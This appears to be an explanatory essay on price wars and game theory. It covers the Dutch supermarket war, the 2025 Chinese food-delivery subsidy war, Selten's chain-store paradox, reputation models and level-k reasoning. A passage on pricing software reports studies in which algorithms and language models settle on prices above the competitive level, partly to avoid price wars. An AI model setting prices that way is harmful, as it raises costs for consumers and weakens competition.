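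Armstrong and Collopy also looked at 20 large American companies whose pricing goals an economist had recorded in the 1950s. Over the following decades, the companies that had aimed at market share or at matching competitors earned lower returns on investment than those that had aimed at profit. The sample is small, and the goals may not have caused the difference, since a company in a crowded, unprofitable industry has more reason to worry about its competitors. Market share can also be worth paying for when size lowers costs, but a firm pursuing it for that reason should be able to estimate the saving, in which case it is aiming at profit.

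### The Dutch supermarket war

Albert Heijn, the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands, had been losing market share for several years while the discounters Aldi and Lidl grew. On 20 October 2003 it cut the prices of more than 1,000 products. Van Heerde, Gijsbrechts and Pauwels studied the effects in *Winners and Losers in a Major Price War* (2008), using the purchases of 1,821 households from 90 weeks before the cuts to 114 weeks after.

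Albert Heijn prepared in complete secrecy, then lowered the price of a 1.5-litre bottle of Coca-Cola from €1.23 to €1.12. Despite the secrecy, its main rivals C1000, Edah and Super de Boer matched or beat the cut within two days. A week later Albert Heijn cut another 550 prices. The price war had sixteen rounds in two years, and Albert Heijn started twelve of them. Food prices fell by 8.2%, stores sold hundreds of products at a loss, and more than 30,000 people in the grocery trade lost their jobs.

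Shoppers visited more stores at first and spent a little more. Later they spread their purchases across stores and spent less. The table shows the change in average weekly household spending that van Heerde and colleagues attributed to the price war, between the quarter before it and the last quarter of 2005.

| Chain | Change in weekly spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Albert Heijn | −€1.09 | Market share stopped falling |
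| C1000 | −€0.85 | Sales growth turned into decline |
| Super de Boer | −€0.56 | Its owner's net sales fell sharply |
| Edah | −€0.32 | Its owner had to sell the chain |
| Aldi and Lidl | Almost none | Market share rose |

Albert Heijn's loss was 10.3%, or about €369 million a year across the country. The six chains together also lost 10.3%, so its share held steady. Its gain was in reputation. Customers rated its prices more favourably than before, but rivals that made similar cuts within days got no such credit. Under the truce condition, the first firm to cut keeps its advantage only until the others reply, so the condition leaves out this gain.

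The war also made shoppers pay more attention to which chains were cheap. This helped Aldi and Lidl, which were still far cheaper than the others and did not need to join in. It hurt Edah and Super de Boer, whose price cuts mostly went to existing customers. Albert Heijn was large enough to make its suppliers bear much of the cost, and some in the industry estimated that manufacturers' margins fell by 80% in three years. The owner of Edah and Super de Boer had neither that power nor much money in reserve.

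Whether Albert Heijn was right to start the war depends on what would have happened otherwise. It was losing customers every year to discounters that had never been part of a truce, so it had no comfortable truce to give up. The shares of its parent company, Ahold, stopped their long decline after the war began, which van Heerde and colleagues interpret as investors' approval. But Ahold had been through a major accounting scandal in 2002, so its shares might have steadied anyway.

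Van Heerde and colleagues recommended that a chain in C1000's position check how much shoppers respond to a rival's price cut before matching it. If the response is small or temporary, better service or a better range may win customers back at less cost. The researchers also thought Albert Heijn had been unwise to announce that it wanted to be cheaper than the market average, since its rivals could prevent this by cutting their own prices.

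### Food delivery in China

The costliest recent price war began when the online retailer JD.com officially launched a food-delivery service in China in February 2025. Meituan then had about 75% of the market and Alibaba's Ele.me about 25%. According to Fortune's *JD.com’s delivery clash with Meituan may worsen $70 billion rout* (2025), JD.com announced more than $1.4 billion in discounts. By April, JPMorgan estimated that JD.com had about 5% of the market and could lose up to 18 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) a year at that scale. Fortune (2025) also reported that Alibaba merged Ele.me into its core business and raised its own subsidies. Meituan spent heavily to keep its customers.

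Retaliation was a weak threat against JD.com because it had no delivery profits to lose, whereas the established companies had much more at stake. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended September 30, 2025* (2025) records a 90.9% rise in selling and marketing expenses over the same quarter of 2024. Meituan's core local business, which includes food delivery, went from a profit of 14.6 billion yuan to a loss of 14.1 billion. Alibaba's operating profit fell from 35.2 billion yuan to 5.4 billion in the same quarter, according to TechNode's *China’s food delivery price war sees Meituan, Alibaba, JD.com incur $14b* (2025).

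*外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026), from China's state broadcaster 央视新闻, reports that the three food delivery companies spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing from April to December 2025. It puts the profit they lost to the price war that year at about 173 billion yuan, which equalled five years of profit for the whole delivery industry at its peak.

Alibaba gained the most market share, though estimates differ. GMT Eight's *Food Delivery War One Year On* (2026) puts Meituan's share in the third quarter of 2025 at 46.9%, Alibaba's at 42.8% and JD.com's at about 10%. *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026), from the business news site 每经网, puts Meituan's share of orders above 50% throughout the peak of the war, and its share by value above 60%. It adds that rivals' subsidies mostly attracted cheap drinks orders from customers who were less likely to come back. If so, order counts overstate what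 Alibaba and JD.com gained from their spending.

The government tried several times to stop the war. In July 2025 the market regulator summoned the companies and told them to compete fairly (Caixin Global, *Chinese Regulators Demand Tech Giants End ‘Instant Retail’ Subsidy War*, 2025), but the heaviest losses came after that. The government opened a formal investigation in January 2026. In June the regulator published draft rules against "long-term, large-scale" subsidies that harm competition. The rules would make platforms disclose each subsidy campaign before and after it runs. Xu (2026), in *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*, reported that the draft would also ban platforms from pricing goods below cost.

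By the third quarter of 2026, the delivery price war had eased. Radar Digital's *Meituan maintains profit as delivery war retreats* (2026) reports that Meituan's marketing expenses were 20.1% lower than a year earlier and that its core local business was back in profit, at 5.7 billion yuan. JD.com's loss on new businesses, including food delivery, fell from 15.7 billion yuan to 9.6 billion, and Alibaba's losses on fast delivery also shrank. Even so, Meituan's core local profit was only about two-fifths of its level two years earlier, and its marketing expenses were about 50% higher, partly because it was expanding its grocery business.

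The regulator and the losses both pushed the companies to end the war, so it is hard to tell which did more. Public pressure may have helped by giving each company a reason to believe that the others would cut back too. Critics such as Zhang and Song worry about this possibility, and argued on the website ProMarket that China's campaign against price wars would make collusion easier. The planned disclosures could have the same effect as Denmark's concrete prices, because a platform that must announce its subsidies in advance can no longer surprise its rivals.

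### Software that replies within minutes

Some sellers now use software to respond to rivals' prices, which almost eliminates the delay. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at five online retailers in the United States. Two could change prices every hour, one every day and two only once a week, and the faster retailers responded quickly when a slower one changed its price. Brown and MacKay showed that these faster responses can raise prices even without a truce. A retailer that sets its price once a week knows that a faster rival will undercut it, so it has little to gain from a low price, much like the price leader in the earlier example that charged 21.4 instead of 20. The weekly retailers charged the most for identical products. Using a model fitted to the data, Brown and MacKay estimated that prices were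 about 5% higher than they would have been if all five retailers had set them at the same time.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They could not see which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often a station altered its price and how fast it responded to its neighbours. They reported in 2024 that margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, and then by more than a quarter. Newer research suggests that high prices need neither an agreement nor a threat. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) that prices can approach the monopoly level when one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that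 never punishes its rival, and the rival simply maximises its own revenue against it. In experiments first circulated in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models soon settled on prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids companies to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, but it may not cover rivals that each run their own software and never communicate.

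## The case that long chains of replies cannot be worked out

If firms A and B know that their contest will end after twelve months, backward induction implies that they should cut their prices in every month, because they would cut them in the twelfth. Few managers would accept that advice in the first month, and sceptics think they would be right to refuse it. Sceptics also think that long chains of replies raise other problems. Some of the sharpest critics are game theorists, including Reinhard Selten, who defined subgame-perfect equilibrium.

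### Selten's chain store

In 1978 Selten imagined a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. One local rival in each town can open a competing shop. The rivals decide one after another, and each sees what happened in the earlier towns. When a rival enters, the chain can either share the market with it or start a price war.

| What happens in a town | Chain earns | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
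| Rival enters, chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The last rival knows that the chain has no later rivals to deter. If this rival enters, the chain will accommodate it and earn 2 rather than fight and earn 0, so the rival enters and earns 2 instead of the 1 it would earn by staying out. The nineteenth rival can work out that a fight in its own town would not change what happens in the last one. The chain therefore has no reason to fight in the nineteenth town either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 rivals enter, the chain accommodates every one, and it earns 40 in total.

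Suppose the chain plans to fight any entrant in the first 17 towns but not in the last three. If the first 17 rivals expect this and stay out, the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if the first ten rivals enter and the chain earns nothing in those towns because it fights them all, it still finishes with 41 if the next seven stay out.

Selten could find no flaw in the induction, yet he wrote that in the chain's place he would follow the deterrence plan, and he had the impression that most people felt the same. *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes a passage in which he wrote that mathematically trained people accept the argument as logic but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". He attributed this to people making decisions on three levels: by routine, by imagining how events might unfold, and by formal reasoning, so that someone who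 has reasoned out an answer may still act on one of the other two.

*Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) introduced an even starker example, now called the centipede game. In Kaneko and Ishikawa's version, two players take turns for up to 100 moves, and at each move the player can stop the game or continue. If the first player stops at once, each gets 2. If the first continues and the second stops, the first gets 1 and the second gets 7. If nobody ever stops, each gets 202. But the second player would get 203 by stopping at the last move, so the first would stop one move earlier, and so on back to the start. By this reasoning, the first player stops immediately and each gets 2. In experiments with shorter versions, most people continue for at least a few moves.

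Rosenthal advised treating such a game as a decision for one person, who puts a probability on every later choice and then works backwards as before. The first player in the centipede game might plan to continue once and stop at the next turn, which gives 6 if the second player also continues and 1 if not. If the second player continues with probability q, this plan is worth 6q + (1 − q) on average, which is better than the 2 from stopping immediately if q is above 0.2.

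This approach still uses backward induction but doesn't assume that everybody else does. The theory doesn't supply the probabilities, so the manager still has to find them.

### How a small doubt rescues the threat

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), published in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, showed why the chain might fight after all. Both trace the paradox to Selten's assumption that the chain's preference for accommodating is common knowledge, meaning that every rival is certain of it, is certain that the other rivals are certain of it, and so on without end. Under this assumption, a rival that had watched the chain fight in nineteen towns in a row would still expect it to accommodate in the twentieth.

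In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is strong, meaning it would rather fight than accommodate, perhaps because its costs are very low or its managers enjoy being tough. Only the chain knows its type. An ordinary chain can now gain by fighting, because that makes it look strong. If it accommodates even once, the rivals learn that it is ordinary, and all the remaining ones enter.

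Whether a rival enters depends on how strong its doubt is and how many towns are left. Kreps and Wilson measure the attraction of entry by a number b between 0 and 1. A rival gains b by entering if the chain accommodates it, and loses 1 − b if the chain fights. Selten's rivals stand to gain 1 or lose 1, which rescales to b = 0.5. In equilibrium a rival stays out if its doubt is greater than bⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. With b = 0.5 and ten towns left, bⁿ is 1/1,024, so any doubt above that keeps the rival out.

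Suppose that the doubt is one in ten. While at least four towns remain, bⁿ is 1/16 or less, which is below the doubt, so rivals stay out. With three left, bⁿ is 1/8, which is above it, so the rival enters. An ordinary chain then fights one time in three. A strong chain always fights, so the overall chance of a fight is 40%, which is worth risking when the gain and the loss are equal. If the chain does fight, the next rival raises its doubt from 10% to 25%, because a strong chain is more likely to fight than an ordinary one.

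The table applies Kreps and Wilson's formulas to all 20 towns, using Selten's payoffs.

| Rivals' doubt at the start | Rivals certain to stay out | Ordinary chain's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 73 |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 82 |
| 1 in 10 | 17 | 91 |

At one in ten, the chain can expect exactly what Selten's deterrence plan would have brought. Its managers were not irrational to want to fight, provided their rivals were a little unsure of them.

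Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a slightly different assumption, that entrants see a small chance that the established firm follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. As that chance shrinks towards zero, fights become very rare, but the threat of one can still keep entrants out. Kreps and Wilson add that the threat can work even if every rival knows that the established firm is ordinary, as long as the rivals are unsure whether the others know it too.

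Milgrom and Roberts thought they saw established firms in real markets fighting rivals to protect a reputation. British and American government studies in the early twentieth century found that shipping companies used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. IBM seemed to worry that a mild response to one maker of compatible equipment would encourage more. When Procter & Gamble took its Folgers coffee into the eastern United States, Maxwell House responded with fierce price wars, which may have persuaded Procter & Gamble to stay out of New York City. None of these cases proves that the established firm was fighting for its reputation, since it might also have wanted to drive out that particular rival.

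Dixit's incumbent has to make fighting profitable. Kreps and Wilson point out that a firm facing many entrants may only need to make fighting possible and leave them unsure whether it would be profitable. A half-idle factory that deters no one in Dixit's model might then be useful.

Reputation doesn't always keep rivals out. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain with Selten's payoffs gives in to the first entrant if its discount factor is below 0.4, because later towns are worth too little to it. If the chain faces a single rival that can enter repeatedly, and is unsure how tough that rival is, both have a reputation to protect. They may then fight for a long time, each losing money in the hope that the other will give up first. Milgrom and Roberts thought this came close to what happened between Folgers and Maxwell House.

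A deeper difficulty is that the theorist chooses what the rivals are unsure about. Trockel (1986) looked for a rational form of deterrence by assuming that players know each other's payoffs but can't see every move. In a later variant, rivals suspect that the chain may have committed itself in advance but can misread the commitment, and the paradox returns in full. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by cleverly choosing what the players are unsure about, and admitted that game theory doesn't help with that choice. The chain's managers would have to know what their rivals suspect about them, which is probably harder to estimate than a rival's costs.

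### Too many equilibria

Selten's paradox disappears if the chain has infinitely many towns, because there is no last rival to reason back from. But Milgrom and Roberts found that, in this case, a believable threat to fight is only one of many equilibria.

The general result is the folk theorem. If a game continues indefinitely and the players are patient enough, almost any combination of average profits they could achieve can arise in equilibrium, provided each player earns more than the minimum the others could hold it to.

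In the example of firms A and B, a firm that cuts alone earns 13 a month and the other earns 5. Neither can force the other's earnings below 7, because a firm that always cuts earns at least that much.

| What the firms do | A's average monthly profit | B's average monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both always hold | 10 | 10 |
| Both always cut | 7 | 7 |
| B always holds, A cuts every second month | 11.5 | 7.5 |
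| A always holds, B cuts every second month | 7.5 | 11.5 |

If δ is at least 0.9, all four patterns are equilibria. In the lopsided ones, both firms expect that if either departs from the pattern, both will cut for ever. B accepts the third pattern because 7.5 is better than 7. Every threat is believable in Selten's sense, so reasoning backward to test credibility doesn't narrow the choice. A's manager needs to know which pattern B has in mind but can't work that out from the payoffs.

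A central complaint in Franklin Fisher's 1989 article in the *RAND Journal of Economics* was that game theorists had mostly produced examples of what could happen when a few firms compete. Economists had long known that many outcomes were possible, and Fisher thought a useful theory would establish what must happen. The following year John Sutton asked in the title of an article whether models that could explain everything explained nothing. A theorist can find a model to fit almost any behaviour, given enough freedom to choose who moves first, what firms can observe and how long they expect to compete.

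Predictions about price wars depend heavily on such choices. Rotemberg and Saloner disagree with Green and Porter about when prices fall, partly because only Rotemberg and Saloner assume that firms can see what their rivals are doing. An outsider may struggle to tell which model fits an industry, and its managers may not know how closely their rivals are watching them.

Carl Shapiro defended the theory in the same issue of the *RAND Journal* as Fisher's article. He saw the variety of models as a reasonable response to the variety of industries, since a manager would choose the model that suited the industry. Garth Saloner argued in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991 that nobody should expect to get a decision by putting a firm's figures into a model. He saw the models as closer to metaphors, useful for showing why a certain kind of move might work. Colin Camerer addressed several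 objections in the same journal, including the fear that game theory can explain anything. He also pointed out that firms might reach an equilibrium by trial and error, as Cournot's spring owners did, so the theory does not depend on managers' ability to reason their way there.

Sutton wanted economists to look for predictions that hold across many models. In 1991 he published one about industries where firms can win customers by spending more on advertising. As such a market grows, the leading firms tend to spend more, which makes it expensive for small firms to keep up, so the market doesn't break up into ever smaller firms. This prediction holds across many reasonable models of how the firms compete on price.

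A few lessons in business strategy are robust in this way. A commitment influences a rival only if the rival can see it and the firm can't easily undo it, whether the firms compete on price or output. Secret discounts are harder to deter than public ones in almost any model of a truce. These lessons help a manager decide what to find out. They help much less with how far to cut a price or whether a particular rival will match the cut, which are the questions a manager usually has to answer. *Managerial Models of Competitive Dynamics* (Reger and Mahoney, 1993) lists two defenders of game theory, Saloner and Camerer, alongside Fisher among those who thought it had not yet fulfilled its promise in empirical research on competition.

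### The size of the tree

The first game tree, in which only A could start a price cut, had three end points. A more realistic tree grows quickly. If three firms each choose among five prices, one round has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible outcomes, and four rounds have 125⁴, or about 244 million, possible paths. A computer can run through that many quickly, but somebody has to estimate what each firm would earn at the end of each path.

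Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged a similar problem in chess. They proved that perfect play must always lead to the same result, whether a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, but said that their proof gave "no practically usable method" for finding out which, as Reger and Mahoney note.

Errors also build up over a chain of replies. Suppose a manager has a 70% chance of being right about each of four successive replies. If the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. To have an even chance of getting all four right, the manager would need to be right about each reply 84% of the time. The 70% is an assumption, and tests on real conflicts suggest it may be too high.

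Those who favour game trees reply that most of the branches don't matter. If each of the three firms would seriously consider only two prices, four rounds have 4,096 paths instead of 244 million. If one firm is also too small for the others to worry about, there are 256. Many paths also lead to the same position. If only the latest prices affect the firms' future earnings, a manager would have 376 positions to consider over the four rounds, even with the full five prices for each firm, compared with nearly two million if every history counted separately.

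Maskin and Tirole used this last shortcut when they assumed that each petrol station looks only at its rival's current price. But it leaves out anything a firm remembers, such as a broken promise or a fight in another town. A manager who uses it can't study reputation, or truces that depend on punishing past price cuts. Dropping unlikely options is also risky, because the most damaging reply may be one that nobody thought worth including.

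The 24% figure also makes the manager's task look harder than it is. With five possible replies at each step, somebody guessing at random would get all four right only once in 625 tries. More importantly, the firm only has to choose its first move now and can reconsider after each reply. If firm A believes there is a 70% chance that B will match a price cut, the cut is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 13 = 8.8 on average. A earns 10 by holding, so it should hold. It would reach the same decision with any estimate above 50%.

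This defence works best for moves that a firm can reverse. A supermarket can withdraw a price cut next week, so it has little need to forecast the fourth reply. A chemical company can't revise its decision to build a thirty-year plant in the same way. Distant replies matter most to such a company, and they are also the hardest for it to predict.

### When the firm doesn't know the game

The argument so far has assumed that the manager can draw the game tree. Reger and Mahoney argue that executives almost never know all the payoffs and have to rely on beliefs about who their competitors are, what those competitors could do and what each outcome would be worth. Any of these beliefs can be wrong. A manager at Meituan who drew a tree of the Chinese food-delivery market in 2023 would have included Ele.me but might easily have left out JD.com.

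Mistakes about payoffs can reverse the advice. When only A can start a price cut, A should hold its price if B would earn 7 by matching the cut, but should cut if B would earn only 4. To tell these cases apart, A has to estimate how much B would earn in a price war that has never happened, and B doesn't publish the accounts A would need.

Reger and Mahoney give an example from the American market for electrical turbines, where General Electric and Westinghouse each had to decide how much capacity to add. A study by Ralph Sultan in the 1970s treated their contest as a prisoners' dilemma with no known end. Each company could see that a large expansion by one would provoke the other and leave both with idle factories, so neither tried it. Porter analysed the prisoners' dilemma as a contest with only one round or a known end, and recommended expanding first. The two versions have the same payoffs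 in a single round but differ in how long the managers expect to compete. Each company would also have to know what the other expected.

If both companies would lose heavily from expanding together, the contest looks more like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Building first then makes sense, because the rival does better by giving way. Reger and Mahoney suggest that companies try to influence which of these games their rivals think they are in. For example, a company might announce that its new plant will replace an old one so that its rival doesn't see the plant as an attack, but this works only if the rival believes the announcement.

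Game theorists handle unknown payoffs with a standard method that John Harsanyi set out in 1967 and 1968. They add an opening move in which chance decides each player's type, and each player learns only its own. Kreps and Wilson used this method for their ordinary and strong chains. Firm A could do the same with B, giving some probability to a B that earns 7 from matching and the rest to a B that earns 4. As long as B chooses by its profits, A should cut only if the B that earns 4 is more likely than the B that earns 7, so a rough estimate of the probabilities will often be enough.

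The method helps much less with possibilities that nobody has thought of. A can't put a probability on an entrant it has never considered, or on a kind of contract that B has yet to invent. A also has to assume that B sees the same tree. Reger and Mahoney therefore recommend starting with managers' own descriptions of the players, options and payoffs, since companies act on what their managers believe. This would help a researcher understand an industry, but it is harder for a company to use because a rival's managers have no reason to agree to be interviewed.

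### Rubinstein's denial

The Israeli game theorist Ariel Rubinstein goes further than most of these critics. In *The best books on Game Theory*, an interview with Sophie Roell for the website Five Books, he said that he had never seen a game theorist use the theory to give more useful advice than a layman could, and that he thought this was impossible in principle. He compared game theory to logic, which is worth studying even though a judge doesn't need it to judge well. He regarded models as fables, and thought a good one could change how people see a situation but couldn't be used to work out what to do in it.

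Rubinstein has held a version of this position for decades. His *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) described the theory as an inquiry into the concepts people use when they reason about conflicts, not an attempt to predict what they will do. He argued that a good model describes a situation as the players perceive it. Deciding what to include takes intuition and common sense, so applying the theory is more of an art than a procedure. Reger and Mahoney took this as encouragement to study managers' beliefs, but Rubinstein drew the bleaker conclusion that the mathematics adds little to the practical advice.

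Rubinstein is also suspicious of how game theory is sold to the public. In *Economic Fables*, he asked who would be interested in it if its name were "A Collection of Models of Rational Decision-Making in Interactive Situations". The blog post *Ariel Rubinstein Has Amazed Me* (2013) quotes his complaint that people who call the euro crisis a prisoners' dilemma or a game of Chicken have only attached a label to it. He thought the label no more profound than a comparison to a Greek tragedy. A consultant who tells a client that its industry is a prisoners' dilemma, and says nothing more, is open to the same objection.

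Rubinstein (2026) turned the argument into a story in *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist*, adapted from Chekhov. An employer has 17 excuses for cutting a governess's pay, each by one rouble, and raises them one at a time. If she refuses a cut, she loses her job, which costs her the equivalent of 8.5 roubles and him 100.

The employer works backwards. With eight or fewer excuses left, she would accept every cut rather than lose 8.5 roubles by refusing. With nine left she would refuse, because accepting would eventually cost her 9, so he would stop asking at that point. If he starts with 17, he can therefore expect her to accept eight cuts. If he starts with 18, accepting the first would lead to nine cuts in all, so she would refuse it and he should ask for nothing. The employer has 17, so he asks for the first rouble. She has already packed her suitcase, and she refuses and leaves.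 He is 100 roubles worse off.

The employer's logic, like the reasoning in Selten's chain, contains no error. His mistake is to bet 100 roubles that the governess will count the excuses as carefully as he does. A defender of game theory could fairly answer that Rosenthal's method would have prevented this mistake. The employer could gain at most 17 roubles if she accepted, so even a 15% chance that she would refuse the first cut was reason enough not to try it.

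Other replies concede more to Rubinstein. The blog post *What use is game theory?* (2011) agrees that the theory has little power to predict real behaviour, but values the discipline of thinking a decision through. Rubinstein might not object, since he accepts that fables can offer insight. Saloner's view of models as metaphors is also close to Rubinstein's, but Saloner expects the insight to improve decisions. A simple story in which a rival matches a price cut may well help a manager who has never considered that possibility, but it is less clear what the mathematics adds for a manager who already considers it.

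*Explaining the Long Peace*, an article on nuclear deterrence, argues that one bad model doesn't discredit the method, just as a collapsed bridge doesn't discredit engineering. The comparison is fair up to a point, but game theorists have far fewer documented successes in business strategy than engineers have bridges that stayed up.

The success they mention most often is the 1994 sale of American radio spectrum to telephone companies. Milgrom and Wilson, who had each helped to explain the chain-store paradox, also helped to design the auction. They shared a Nobel prize in 2020 for their work on auctions. Rubinstein told Roell that the press and some game theorists were wrong to treat the sale as a triumph for the theory. In his 2026 article he quotes Wilson and Alvin Roth, who wrote in 2019 that models play "a less heroic, stand-alone role" in designing markets than in pure theory. Much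 of the work is persuading people, testing designs and fixing what goes wrong.

Even if the auction was a success, conditions were unusually favourable. The government wrote the rules, so it knew who could bid, what each bidder could do and when the bidding would end. Companies bidding in such an auction know most of this too. Procter & Gamble knew far less when it took Folgers east, because there were no set rules for how Maxwell House could respond.

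## The case for matching how few steps rivals really think

Rosenthal advised players to put a probability on each later choice, but left them to find the probabilities. Behavioural economists, including Rosemarie Nagel, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Vincent Crawford, have tried to supply those probabilities by measuring how people reason in games. Their work suggests that most people facing an unfamiliar game take only a few steps of reasoning about their opponents. On this view, a firm should estimate how far its rival will reason and choose the best response.

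### Guessing what others will guess

In the standard experiment, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call this game the beauty contest, because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which people guess which faces others will find the most beautiful. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody should guess higher than that. If nobody does, nobody should guess higher than 45, and so on down to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. But *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the average guess in experiments is typically between 20 and 35, so someone who reasons all the way to 0 will usually lose.

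Level-k reasoning explains the guesses by how many steps of reasoning each player takes. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, which most researchers assume is choosing at random. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player, who thinks everyone else is at level 0, guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is at level 1 and guesses about 22. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the experiments and concludes that most people take between one and three steps.

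In a cognitive hierarchy, players have a more realistic view of each other. A level-3 player knows that the others include some at levels 0, 1 and 2, and knows how common each of these is relative to the others. The player's mistake is to think that nobody else has reached level 3. Camerer and colleagues assumed that the share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τᵏ / k!

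Here τ is the average number of steps, e is about 2.718, and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1. The ratio of players at each level to players at the level below falls as the level rises. If τ is 1.5, there are three-quarters as many players at level 2 as at level 1, and half as many at level 3 as at level 2. Camerer and colleagues thought this plausible because each extra step puts more strain on working memory. Their median estimate of τ was 1.61 in 24 sets of beauty contest data, and values between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games. They suggested using 1.5 for other games.

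| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |
| 5 or more | 2% | 7 or less | 22 |

If a large group with these shares made the level-k guesses, the winning number would be about 20. Level-2 players would come closest, and level-4 players would miss by about 10 because they would overestimate how many steps everyone else thinks. With the cognitive hierarchy guesses, the winning number would be about 22, and the deepest thinkers would do best because they judge the group most accurately. So deep reasoning helps only players who also judge the others correctly.

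*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) proves a more general result. In its model, if players can see clearly how sophisticated the others are, each further step of reasoning reduces their losses. If they can't, they overrate each other, and further steps reduce losses only up to a point and then increase them. Language models seem prone to the same error. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that ChatGPT and Claude often lose guessing games because they overestimate how logical people are.

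The cognitive hierarchy model doesn't always fit how people play. When only two people play the beauty contest, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose. Under the model, everyone above level 0 should see this, or 78% of players if τ is 1.5. More people do choose 0 than in the three-player game, but Camerer and colleagues acknowledged that the share falls well short of their model's prediction.

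### When one more step reverses the decision

Firms often choose between two actions, where a single step of reasoning can matter a great deal. Suppose two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only one. If one enters, it earns 6. If both enter, each loses 4. A firm that stays out earns 0.

A level-1 firm expects its rival to decide by tossing a coin. Entering is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, so the firm enters. A level-2 firm expects a level-1 rival to enter, so it stays out. A level-3 firm expects a level-2 rival to stay out, so it enters, and the choice keeps alternating at each further level. The extra steps don't make the decision better. If a level-3 firm meets a level-1 firm, both enter and the level-3 firm loses 4, the same as if it had stopped at level 1.

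Camerer and colleagues saw this kind of alternation as a reason to prefer their own model. With τ at 1.5, the choice still alternates at first, but the expected gain or loss from entering shrinks. A level-2 firm values entering at −2, a level-3 firm at about 0.5, and a level-4 firm at about −0.1, and further steps hardly change the estimate.

About 59% of firms in this population would enter. That is very close to the 60% in the Nash equilibrium where both firms choose at random, because entering is worth exactly 0 when the rival enters 60% of the time. A group of shallow thinkers can therefore look almost perfectly rational. Likewise, in market entry experiments, the number of people who enter is close to the number the market can support even when they play only once, a result the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "magic".

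A manager who knows only the population average gains little from it, because the expected payoff from entering is about 0.1. Knowing that this particular rival is at level 2 raises that payoff to 6, so the manager should enter.

In some markets a firm gains little even from knowing its rival's level. Cournot's spring owners moved from 30 units each to 40 by responding to one another in turn. In level-k reasoning, an owner works through the same steps mentally before selling anything, and stops early. If the rival stays at 30, an owner earns 2,025 by selling 45, the best response, and 2,000 by selling the equilibrium quantity of 40. If the rival sells 45, the best response earns 1,406 and the equilibrium quantity earns 1,400. An owner who ignored the rival's level and sold 40 would therefore lose at most a little over 1% in these two cases.

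Von Stackelberg's leader has more at stake, because it needs the follower to cut back. In the earlier example, the leader earned 1,012.5 by making 45 units, compared with 900 if both firms chose at once. Suppose that half of all followers respond as the model assumes, and the other half make 30 units whatever the leader does. Building for 45 units then earns the leader 1,012.5 against the first kind of follower and 675 against the second. The average is about 844, less than the 900 it would earn by not trying to lead. Its best choice is 35 units, which earns about 919 on average.

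Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, found something similar when two firms choose both how much to produce and when to commit to it. At realistic values of τ, the Stackelberg outcome disappears. The firms often produce the Cournot quantities, and a firm that does move first may choose an output between the Cournot quantity and the Stackelberg leader's.

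### Experiments with the centipede game

Rosenthal's centipede game shows what people do when the equilibrium depends on a long chain of replies. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of students play it for money. In the basic version, the first student could either end the game by taking 40 cents and leaving 10 for the other, or pass. Every pass doubled the pile, and if the students passed at all four moves, they received $6.40 and $1.60. The first student stopped at once, as backward induction implies, in only 37 of 662 games across this version, a longer one and one with higher stakes.

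McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by assuming that a small percentage of players are altruists who like to pass. According to a 1994 article in Caltech's magazine, *Engineering & Science*, a selfish player then gains by passing for a while, since the opponent may take this player for an altruist and pass back. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain store fights entrants for much the same reason. The magazine also reported that Caltech students took the money so quickly that few of their games reached the later rounds.

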